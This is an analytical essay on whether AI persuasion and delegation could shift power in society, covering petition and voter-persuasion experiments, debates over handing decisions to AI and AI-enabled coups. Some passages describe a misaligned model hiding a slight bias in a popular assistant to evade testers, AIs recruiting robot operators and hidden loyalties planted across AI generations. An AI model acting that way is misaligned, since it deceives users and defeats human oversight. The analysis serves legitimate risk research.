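He finds several steps missing. One is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank, and if the public blames AI for a wave of redundancies, it may not matter much whether AI caused them. Another is organised action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters used their 2023 strike to demand rules on AI. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies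 to organise on the other side.

Jedlička also thinks the scenario neglects early decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the British law of 1846 that set a standard width for railway tracks. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide drift less likely. Finally, he thinks the scenario also leaves out psychological reactions, since some people will become attached to AI systems and others will resist them because they feel their freedom is under threat.

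The "social singularity" in his title is the point at which people's expectation of superintelligence provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. Some signs of a reaction have already appeared. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in 2026, 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community.

The historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before any revolt. Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and gave reasons why they might fail. But Jedlička's criticism does weaken the idea that people would delegate decisions without a contest. If supporters and opponents of AI organised against each other, both would try to win over the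 public, and persuasion would matter again.

### The argument for handing over on purpose

Nobody chooses the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But some people who work on AI expect a deliberate handover, or at least have stopped looking for an alternative. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone at a large AI laboratory who said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying. Ball, who rejects this attitude, calls it the "silent consensus" and says that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

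Others favor handing over decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can design them to be, and much more intelligent. They could also keep up with events that moved too fast for any human government. They would have to reflect on moral questions and change their values when they met a good argument, because preserving present-day values would preserve our mistakes.

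The post sets six conditions for the handover. There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They must be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values and consistent in their preferences. They must be much more intelligent than people before they make most decisions, and have already done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. One peaceful route would be to give AIs political rights and let them become the majority.

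Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital, and that keeping people in charge would disenfranchise those minds instead. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The post also compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and people might be unable to dismiss AIs that were far more capable and held a majority of the votes.

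The post's author assumes that persuasion often fails, and expects that most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was extremely important. The author therefore thinks that keeping people in charge with AI as their adviser wouldn't be enough. This creates a difficulty, since the same people would have to agree to the handover. The author answers that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that the head of a company may choose a more able successor despite some disagreements.

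### The dispute of November 2026

The idea became a public dispute when Mills (2026) reported on discussions inside Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios. According to her sources, some employees agreed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reasoned that once AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

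Mills connected this view with public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead research projects and give orders to humans, and suggested that AI systems could decide how an economy distributes resources. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman also defended human agency.

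Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared government by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made faster and better decisions. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software.

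Amodei opposes AI government outright but has mixed views on automating tasks. He thinks automation could save many lives, but he would consider limits where AI builds its own successors or where people lose their jobs too quickly to adapt. Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction between governing and performing tasks, since driving safely is a task, but an AI that distributes an economy's resources is much closer to a government.

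The distinction is reasonable for a single decision, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how delegated tasks could add up to governing. Suppose a ministry uses one AI to draft regulations, another to check them against existing law and a third to decide appeals. The minister still signs everything, but after ten years there may be nobody at the ministry who can write a regulation or explain why an appeal failed. The AIs would then be governing in practice, though no one had proposed it.

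*Being Against Handoverism*, an online essay, argues that AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no workable alternative. Its author knows of only one plan that is neither a handover nor at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman have since suggested something in between in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be hard to keep unless rival companies and countries kept it too.

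### Trust as a link between conversation and delegation

Delegation supports the objector's claim that institutions matter more than opinion experiments suggest. In Kulveit's scenario, households stop receiving wages whether or not a chatbot has changed anyone's mind. But delegation gives less support to the idea that an AI would get its way through money or force, because the owners, managers and officials make the changes themselves.

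If people hand over decisions to an AI willingly, how much conversation matters depends on why they do it. A firm under pressure from its competitors might give an AI control of its purchasing without trusting it much. A patient choosing between a doctor and an AI, or a minister deciding whose advice to follow, has more freedom to refuse, so trust is likely to matter more.

People can come to trust a system without talking to it. Supporters of delegation often cite self-driving cars, where the argument for letting the car drive is a lower accident rate. Rushing's fictional politician relied on her AI largely because it had been right before, but it advised her in conversation, so she learned how good it was by talking with it.

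Conversation might also build trust through attachment. Jedlička reviews research showing that people apply social expectations to machines that behave in humanlike ways, and can form lasting one-sided bonds with them. In an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026), children formed strong bonds with home robots within days, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Those robots couldn't speak, so the bonds didn't depend on conversation. Jedlička expects robots that can talk to seem even more like members of the family, but also expects some people to rebel against a machine that seems to watch them or tell them what to do.

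This is indirect evidence, because a child who finds a robot comforting hasn't let it decide anything. The opinion experiments are also indirect, since they measure whether people agree with a policy after talking to an AI, not whether they would let the AI choose it. A more direct test would give two groups the same AI adviser for a month, with the same record of good and bad advice. One group would talk with it freely, and the other would only see its recommendations on a screen. The researchers would then offer to let the adviser invest £100 of each participant's own money, and compare how many people in each group accepted.

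## How far persuasion carries into action and whole populations

Chatbots could strongly influence society only if they reached a great many people and people acted on what they heard. Offering people the chance to invest their own money after talking with an AI would test what they do, not only what they say.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that tested whether conversation changes behaviour. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading model, which tried to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

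To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 percentage points, and the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between the two results doesn't measure model progress alone, because the prompts and some of the petitions also changed.

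These effects are large. Hackenburg and colleagues found them similar to or larger than those in earlier randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassers. But signing a petition is a small act, and the results were weaker when the researchers asked for more. In the first experiment, participants who had talked with the persuasive AI gave the sponsoring organisation 8 pence more of their bonus than the control group did. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking the screen up to 100 times, and the persuaded group made only 2.3 more clicks. When one petition, on child poverty, was excluded, the difference in clicks could have been due to chance.

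### A mismatch within conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conversations that did most to raise support for a petition did most to raise signing. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

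These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few points. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a moderate link is still possible. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation for attitudes to explain.

The results on information are stronger evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. In conditions where participants said they had learned more, they also tended to change their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between learning and signing were slightly negative. Of the eight prompts, the one telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. The best prompt for signatures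 let the model use any mix of the other strategies, and the second best had it help people plan when and where they would act.

*Just the Facts* (2026) also supports the link between information and belief. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories far less when the AI had to argue without evidence. An AI that supplied relevant facts, but was not instructed to persuade, reduced belief about as much as the standard version.

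In the petition experiments, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, of whom 300 favour a new bus lane. One chatbot convinces 70 of the other 700 that the lane is a good idea, but none of them acts on it. Another chatbot changes nobody's mind but gets 60 of the 300 supporters to attend a council meeting. An opinion experiment would measure an effect of 7 percentage points for the first chatbot and none for the second, even though only the second led anyone to act.

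The channel-mismatch objection contrasts conversation with other channels, but the petition results show a mismatch within conversation too, between changing opinions and prompting action. Even if a superintelligence influenced society entirely by talking, forecasts based on opinion scores could be too high or too low. Opinion scores may exaggerate how much people will do for a cause they have just come to like, and they don't measure an AI's ability to rouse people who already agree with it. An AI that wanted to pressure a government might need only that ability.

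### Receiving and accepting a message

All these participants were paid to talk with a chatbot. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. A voter who skips an advert never reaches the second step, however good the advert is. Experiments with paid volunteers ensure that people receive the message, and measure only whether they accept it.

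Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*. In their first experiment, in December 2024, 5,198 Americans either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a video. The chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the three-minute video, which had worked well in earlier research, a teacher explained why he held the same view. A control group watched something unrelated.

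The chatbot and the teacher were equally persuasive. Each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points when the researchers asked again five weeks later. The researchers told half the people who talked with the chatbot that it was human, which made no difference.

The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the teacher with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot still did no better than the adverts, even though talking with it took much longer than watching one.

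### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to persuade people who weren't already sitting in an experiment. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with their chatbot, first without payment and then for a $1 reward. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The calculation is

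cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect.

A conversation that cost $3.68 and had a lasting effect of 5 pp therefore comes to $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign video before a YouTube clip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
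| Chatbot, Meta advert with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who says in a survey that they support the policy, and that answer is easier to get than a vote.

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because the calculation assumes that a video keeps only 1% of its laboratory effect when people see it in ordinary life, but applies no such discount to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate how much of the video's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer on the grounds that real campaigns often achieve very little. At 14%, the video would have a lasting effect of 0.7 pp and would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The video is cheaper than any of the chatbot methods as long as it keeps more than about 2% of its laboratory effect.

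It is fair to treat chatbots and videos somewhat differently, since someone typing replies to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta, so the full laboratory effect is probably too high an estimate.

The chatbot was also hard to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert with the $1 reward, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing that advert to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so recruiting all of them would persuade about 5,500 voters.

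### What newer models change

The Claude models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. This time the chatbots were more persuasive than a campaign advert. On the immigration question they raised support by 20.3 pp on average, compared with 13.5 pp for the advert. On the minimum wage they raised it by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an advert, though the advert figure came from the earlier study. Another experiment that November found Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

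If the newer models' effects faded at the same rate, the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot would fall from between $48 and $74 to between about $31 and $47. The experiments measured only immediate effects, so nobody knows whether they faded at that rate. The models are now more than a year old, and later ones may be more persuasive, but that wouldn't make more people click on the advert.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether information makes chatbots more persuasive. A prompt to rely on facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes of opinion, while citing named sources and statistics was associated with almost none. These associations may not be causal, because a chatbot may be more likely to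 suggest action to someone who is already changing their mind.

### From one conversation to a population

To estimate how far a campaign would move a whole population, we can multiply three numbers:

population shift = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that persists.

Take a country of 100 million voters, and suppose an outside campaigner shows all of them the advert with the $1 reward. About 0.9% talk with the chatbot. It moves them by 13 pp, and 38% of that remains after five weeks, as in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. The shift is

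0.009 × 13 pp × 0.38 ≈ 0.04 pp,

or around 44,000 people.

Now suppose that 40% of the same voters use one company's AI assistant, and that half of them bring up the issue with it during the campaign. The assistant then reaches 20% of voters without any advertising. The table gives the results for an assistant that argues as hard as the experimental chatbots and for one that leans so slightly that its effect is a tenth as large.

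| Who is persuading | Share reached | Effect | Share that persists | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside campaigner | 0.9% | 13 pp | 38% | 0.04 pp |
| Assistant that argues hard | 20% | 13 pp | 38% | 1 pp |
| Assistant that leans slightly | 20% | 1.3 pp | 38% | 0.1 pp |

The slightly biased assistant moves more than twice as many people as the campaigner arguing at full strength. Ben Tappin, who also worked on the petition experiments, makes the general point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

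The persistence figure is the least certain of the three over longer periods. In the contest with expert persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which would cut all the shifts in the table by more than half. An assistant could make up for this by returning to the subject. If each month's conversation added another 13 pp and 38% of the total survived to the next month, the effect remaining before each new conversation would level off at about 8 pp, compared with 5 pp a month after a single conversation. That assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely if the user has heard the arguments before.

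### The reach of assistants

Assistants already have very large audiences. In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues wrote that public language models had more than 100 million monthly users. They thought even weak biases could noticeably shift political beliefs among so many people. By September 2026, OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In October, PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

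Many people use both products, and most of their conversations have nothing to do with politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults, conducted just after the July 2024 election, in which people had relied mainly on television and other traditional media for political information. The survey is more than two years old, but it is a reminder that far more people use an assistant than hear about any particular issue from it.

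An assistant also has an advantage over a campaigner because the user opens the conversation, usually to get help, and may not think of the answer as an attempt to persuade. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined a campaign contacting them, and judged the contact more harshly when it came from an AI or was meant to change their minds. An assistant avoids both of these harsher judgments if people ask it for help with something else.

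A language model can influence readers without being asked to. The sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues at Yale had people read summaries of two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. AI Productivity reports that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, written without instructions to take a side, moved readers' opinions modestly in a liberal direction compared with Wikipedia's.

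People may also come to use an assistant for more things as they get used to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, only those whose conversations had become personal were more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with a person. In shorter experiments, 70% of people who had spent five minutes telling an AI about an emotional experience said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked with a stranger.

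None of this concerned politics, but in terms of Zaller's steps, it suggests that conversation can increase future exposure even when it changes no opinions. An assistant may get more of people's attention as they use it, whereas a campaign advert has to attract their attention anew each time.

### Evidence from elections and online platforms

Researchers have tested chatbots on recruited participants during real elections. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which a chatbot argued for one of the candidates. About a third of the change in opinion remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote. People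 felt somewhat warmer towards the candidate they opposed without turning against their own. David Rand, one of the researchers, warned that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and he considers getting them to engage a high bar.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied an assistant that wasn't designed to persuade. Around the November 2024 election, they gave some California voters a chatbot that answered questions from the official guide to the state's referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital version of the guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. So an assistant can reach voters during a campaign without changing the result, if its makers want that.

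Simple attempts at influence on social media can fail. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either people or bots. The awards did not make the recipients more active, and could make them less active when a bot said it had picked the winner by lottery. Oda and colleagues caution that users might be less resistant to a bot that could hold a humanlike conversation.

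The owner of a platform can influence people without talking to them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may not apply everywhere. It still supports the objection in one respect, because the influence came from control of a system people already used and didn't require anyone to win an argument.

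Evidence on ordinary chatbot use is thinner. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After the release of ChatGPT, commenters' positions became more polarised while their tone became milder. But much else happened in politics over the same period, and people may have written some of the comments with ChatGPT's help, which could change the text without changing what they believed. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a long-running field experiment, notes that nobody had adequately tested the long-term political effects of everyday use.

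### Rival AIs

A country's voters would probably not all hear from the same AI. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes a Financial Times analysis in which Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All four moved people with extreme views towards the middle.

If two assistants are equally persuasive in opposite directions, overall opinion shifts toward the side of the one with more users, but by much less than it would without the rival. Suppose one assistant reaches 30% of voters and the other reaches 20%, and each has a lasting effect of 1 percentage point on the people it reaches. Alone, the larger assistant would shift the population by 0.3 percentage points. With the rival, the net shift is 0.1 percentage points, which could still decide a close election.

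Experiments with people offer some support for the idea that opposing arguments weaken each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants whose chatbots always opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbots gave a balance of views. Only 83 people took part, and the chatbots were meant to prepare them for a discussion, not to compete for their support.

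*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models debating each other argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. If that held with human audiences, two copies of the same model on opposite sides wouldn't be evenly matched. But the judge appears to have been another model, so the result may reflect what AIs find convincing.

A rival could also attack the persuader's credibility instead of its arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people changed their views less when they were told beforehand that the AI was politically biased, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The chatbot in that experiment was correcting misconceptions, so a tactic that can protect people from manipulation can also turn them against an accurate source.

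Warnings may help too, though the evidence is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect, and belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by about 9 points. Warnings may protect political opinions better than beliefs that conflict with plain facts, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

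### How cheap persuasion is

People who expect a capable AI to use persuasion first usually say that it needs no property. In the unpaid Meta campaign, running the AI cost about 5 cents of the $3.68 spent on each conversation, and advertising accounted for the rest. So the arguments were nearly free, but the attention wasn't. If the audience had also been free, the same arithmetic would give

$0.05 ÷ 0.05 = $1 per persuaded voter,

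compared with $74 for the outsider.

An AI that wanted to change public opinion from outside would therefore need a large advertising budget, and even then most people would ignore the invitation. That makes persuasion a poor option for such an AI until it has money. A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience, and so would a misaligned model inside that assistant, even though it owned nothing. The model's main risk would be getting caught. Testers, journalists and rival companies can ask an assistant the same question and compare the answers, so a strong bias would be hard to hide. A slight bias would be easier to hide and, as the population example suggests, could still reach more people than an open campaign.

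The cost per voter matters much less to an AI that needs only a few helpers, since it could spend months persuading one engineer. But the people in these experiments were only signing petitions and giving away pennies, while the AI would be asking the engineer to risk losing a career or going to prison.

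## Whether power over society still depends on human cooperation

If an AI needs an engineer to risk prison for it, the engineer's opinion matters a great deal, whatever the rest of the country thinks. Every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people. Whether conversation and power are separate channels depends largely on whether a superintelligence, or a person who commands one, would need it too.

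### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic case that power depends on human cooperation in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He asked how a few people can so easily govern many, when the many are physically stronger, and answered that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

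Hume used "opinion" to mean a few basic beliefs: that government benefits people and the existing one is as good as any they could easily get, that it has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He considered fear, affection and the hope of reward secondary. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength. People fear him because others would enforce his orders, and his enforcers obey because they accept his authority or think that everyone else does.

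If Hume is right, the power of money and institutions depends on opinion. An AI with a billion dollars in the bank can spend it only while the bank's staff honour the account, and a judge can freeze the account only if the staff obey. Hume also noticed that a class of people may own much of a country and still not govern it if the constitution gives them no share in power, because the public won't accept their claim. If they have even a small share, as the House of Commons once had, they can gradually enlarge it. By the same reasoning, an AI with a modest official role might be better placed to gain power than a much richer one with no recognised standing.

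This weakens the contrast between power and opinion, but it doesn't justify the inference from chatbot experiments. A driver can oppose a road charge and still pay it because he thinks the council has a right to collect it. A chatbot that moved his view of the charge by 10 points might not change that belief. Hume thought such beliefs came largely from long attachment to old institutions, which a 15-minute conversation is unlikely to undo. Russell's reservation also applies, since force can produce opinion as well as depend on it.

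Hume thought the difficulty of influencing people repeatedly also protected them. He argued that the crown could sway elections because they came only once every seven years, but that no skill, popularity or revenue would be enough if it had to win people over for every vote. An assistant that talks with a billion people every week might not face that limit.

### What changes when machines do the work

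Hume's argument relies on the fact that one person can do very little alone. A ruler with 50,000 armed robots would only have to make sure they followed his instructions, and wouldn't have to persuade them to support him.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes how wealth and political power could become concentrated. He presents this as a worst case, not the most likely future. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and give them money and military-grade security. The companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. Firms elsewhere reorganise around AI and cut their staff. The AI companies can then raise their prices and take most of the profit.

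An AI company in this position could punish a firm, or a whole country, by cutting off its AI. Carvalho compares this to a national strike. The company could also secretly give a customer worse AI agents, and the customer might never be able to prove it. This power works by controlling supply, which fits the channel-mismatch objection. But Carvalho expects the companies to spend money on lobbying, political donations and persuading the public to accept their authority, so at this stage they would still care what people thought.

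He then makes a more radical argument, which overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions that no longer need people. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. Even a feudal lord, who had few legal limits on his power, needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars, uses the profit to pay cooks and gardeners, and pays tax along the way. If the family converted the factory to make robots that cooked and gardened for them, they would have no sales to tax and no workers to keep on good terms with.

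How concentrated the economy becomes depends on the cost of AI. Carvalho accepts that if anyone could develop and run advanced AI cheaply, as seemed possible after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, companies would lose the power to cut their customers off. But elites could still stop needing workers, and he thinks this could undermine democracy no matter how many companies sold AI.

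The elites might still support everyone else, because people support others for reasons besides needing their work, and robots would make generosity cheaper. The elites would also have to keep what they owned. Shares and land titles have value because courts and police enforce them, which is an instance of what Hume called the opinion of a right to property. A robot that obeys only the person with its password makes ownership depend less on the courts. So Carvalho's worst case depends heavily on who can command the machines, especially the armed ones.

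### Replacing the people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and officials sometimes resign. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry led to the appointment of a new one.

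A leader could remove this check by replacing people with AI systems loyal to him. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict. The robots may then obey an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

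The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret. In Kastner's scenario, he has each generation of AI systems build hidden loyalty to him into the next, until such systems are running military equipment. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, hack other people's robots or plan how to gain power.

Plotters may not need to control a whole army. Forethought notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and that some required only a few battalions because other forces stayed out of the way. In one of its scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell every officer that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Each officer then thinks that resistance is hopeless because the others have accepted the coup, even though the officers like the plotters no better than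 before.

Hume allowed for this when he wrote that a tyrant's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others". The adviser's text changes what the officers expect others to do, yet an experiment in which they rated the government before and after reading it might find no effect. In this case, distinguishing persuasion from power is less useful than distinguishing what people want from what they expect others to do.

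AI systems could also refuse orders. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law, dividing command among several people, buying military AI from more than one developer and giving people a reliable way to switch it off. A robot that followed such rules might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But it might also know less about what was happening around it, so a ruler might be able to trick it with false reports. A determined leader could also try to remove the rules. In 2025, Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them.

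### An army of 100,000 and a team of ten

An invented example shows how automation could change whose opinion matters. Suppose a regime needs 100,000 soldiers to put down protests, and survives as long as no more than 10% of them refuse. If each soldier has a 5% chance of refusing, about 5,000 refuse and the regime survives. If the protesters' campaign raises that chance to 15%, about 15,000 refuse and the regime falls. Chatbots also shift opinions on policy questions by about 10 percentage points, though changing a rating is much easier than getting a soldier to mutiny.

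Now suppose that robots do the soldiers' work and ten human operators control them. If all ten have to approve an order, and each has a 15% chance of refusing, the chance that the order goes through is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%.

If any one of them can give the order alone, it fails only if all ten refuse, which is extremely unlikely.

| Each person's chance of refusing | 100,000 soldiers | Ten operators, all must agree | Ten operators, any one is enough |
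|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Regime survives | 60% chance the order goes through | Almost certain to go through |
| 15% | Regime falls | 20% | Almost certain to go through |
| 50% | Regime falls | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently. But soldiers watch one another, and a few refusals can quickly become a mutiny. Operators in the same room might influence each other even more.

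The regime can also choose ten operators much more carefully than 100,000 soldiers. An army that large will contain many people who share the public's doubts, whereas the operators could be the ruler's cousins. They would also be easier to pay, since a budget of $100 million comes to $1,000 per soldier or $10 million per operator. Public opinion therefore becomes a poor guide to whether the regime will survive, while the opinions of the ten operators become extremely important. An opponent would try to win them over, and so would an AI that wanted the robots for itself, much as it might recruit human proxies. Persuasion might therefore focus on fewer people before it became less important overall.

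A similar change could help people who want to attack a government. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that as models with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos spread, a smaller group with less expertise could disrupt a state's digital infrastructure. The group would still be far from ruling the country, but a brief disruption at the right moment might help a coup succeed.

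But the regime in the example still needs far more than ten people. Its robots need electricity, spare parts and chips, and the people who supply these could stop work. To know how much cooperation the ruler needs, we would have to count everyone the machines depend on.

### When AI could do without people

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier work supplied the figures for Karnofsky's argument, has proposed a way to tell when that number reaches zero. In a January 2026 post, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build the buildings to house them. She thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within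 ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with Cotra for the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Part of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but haven't written down. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

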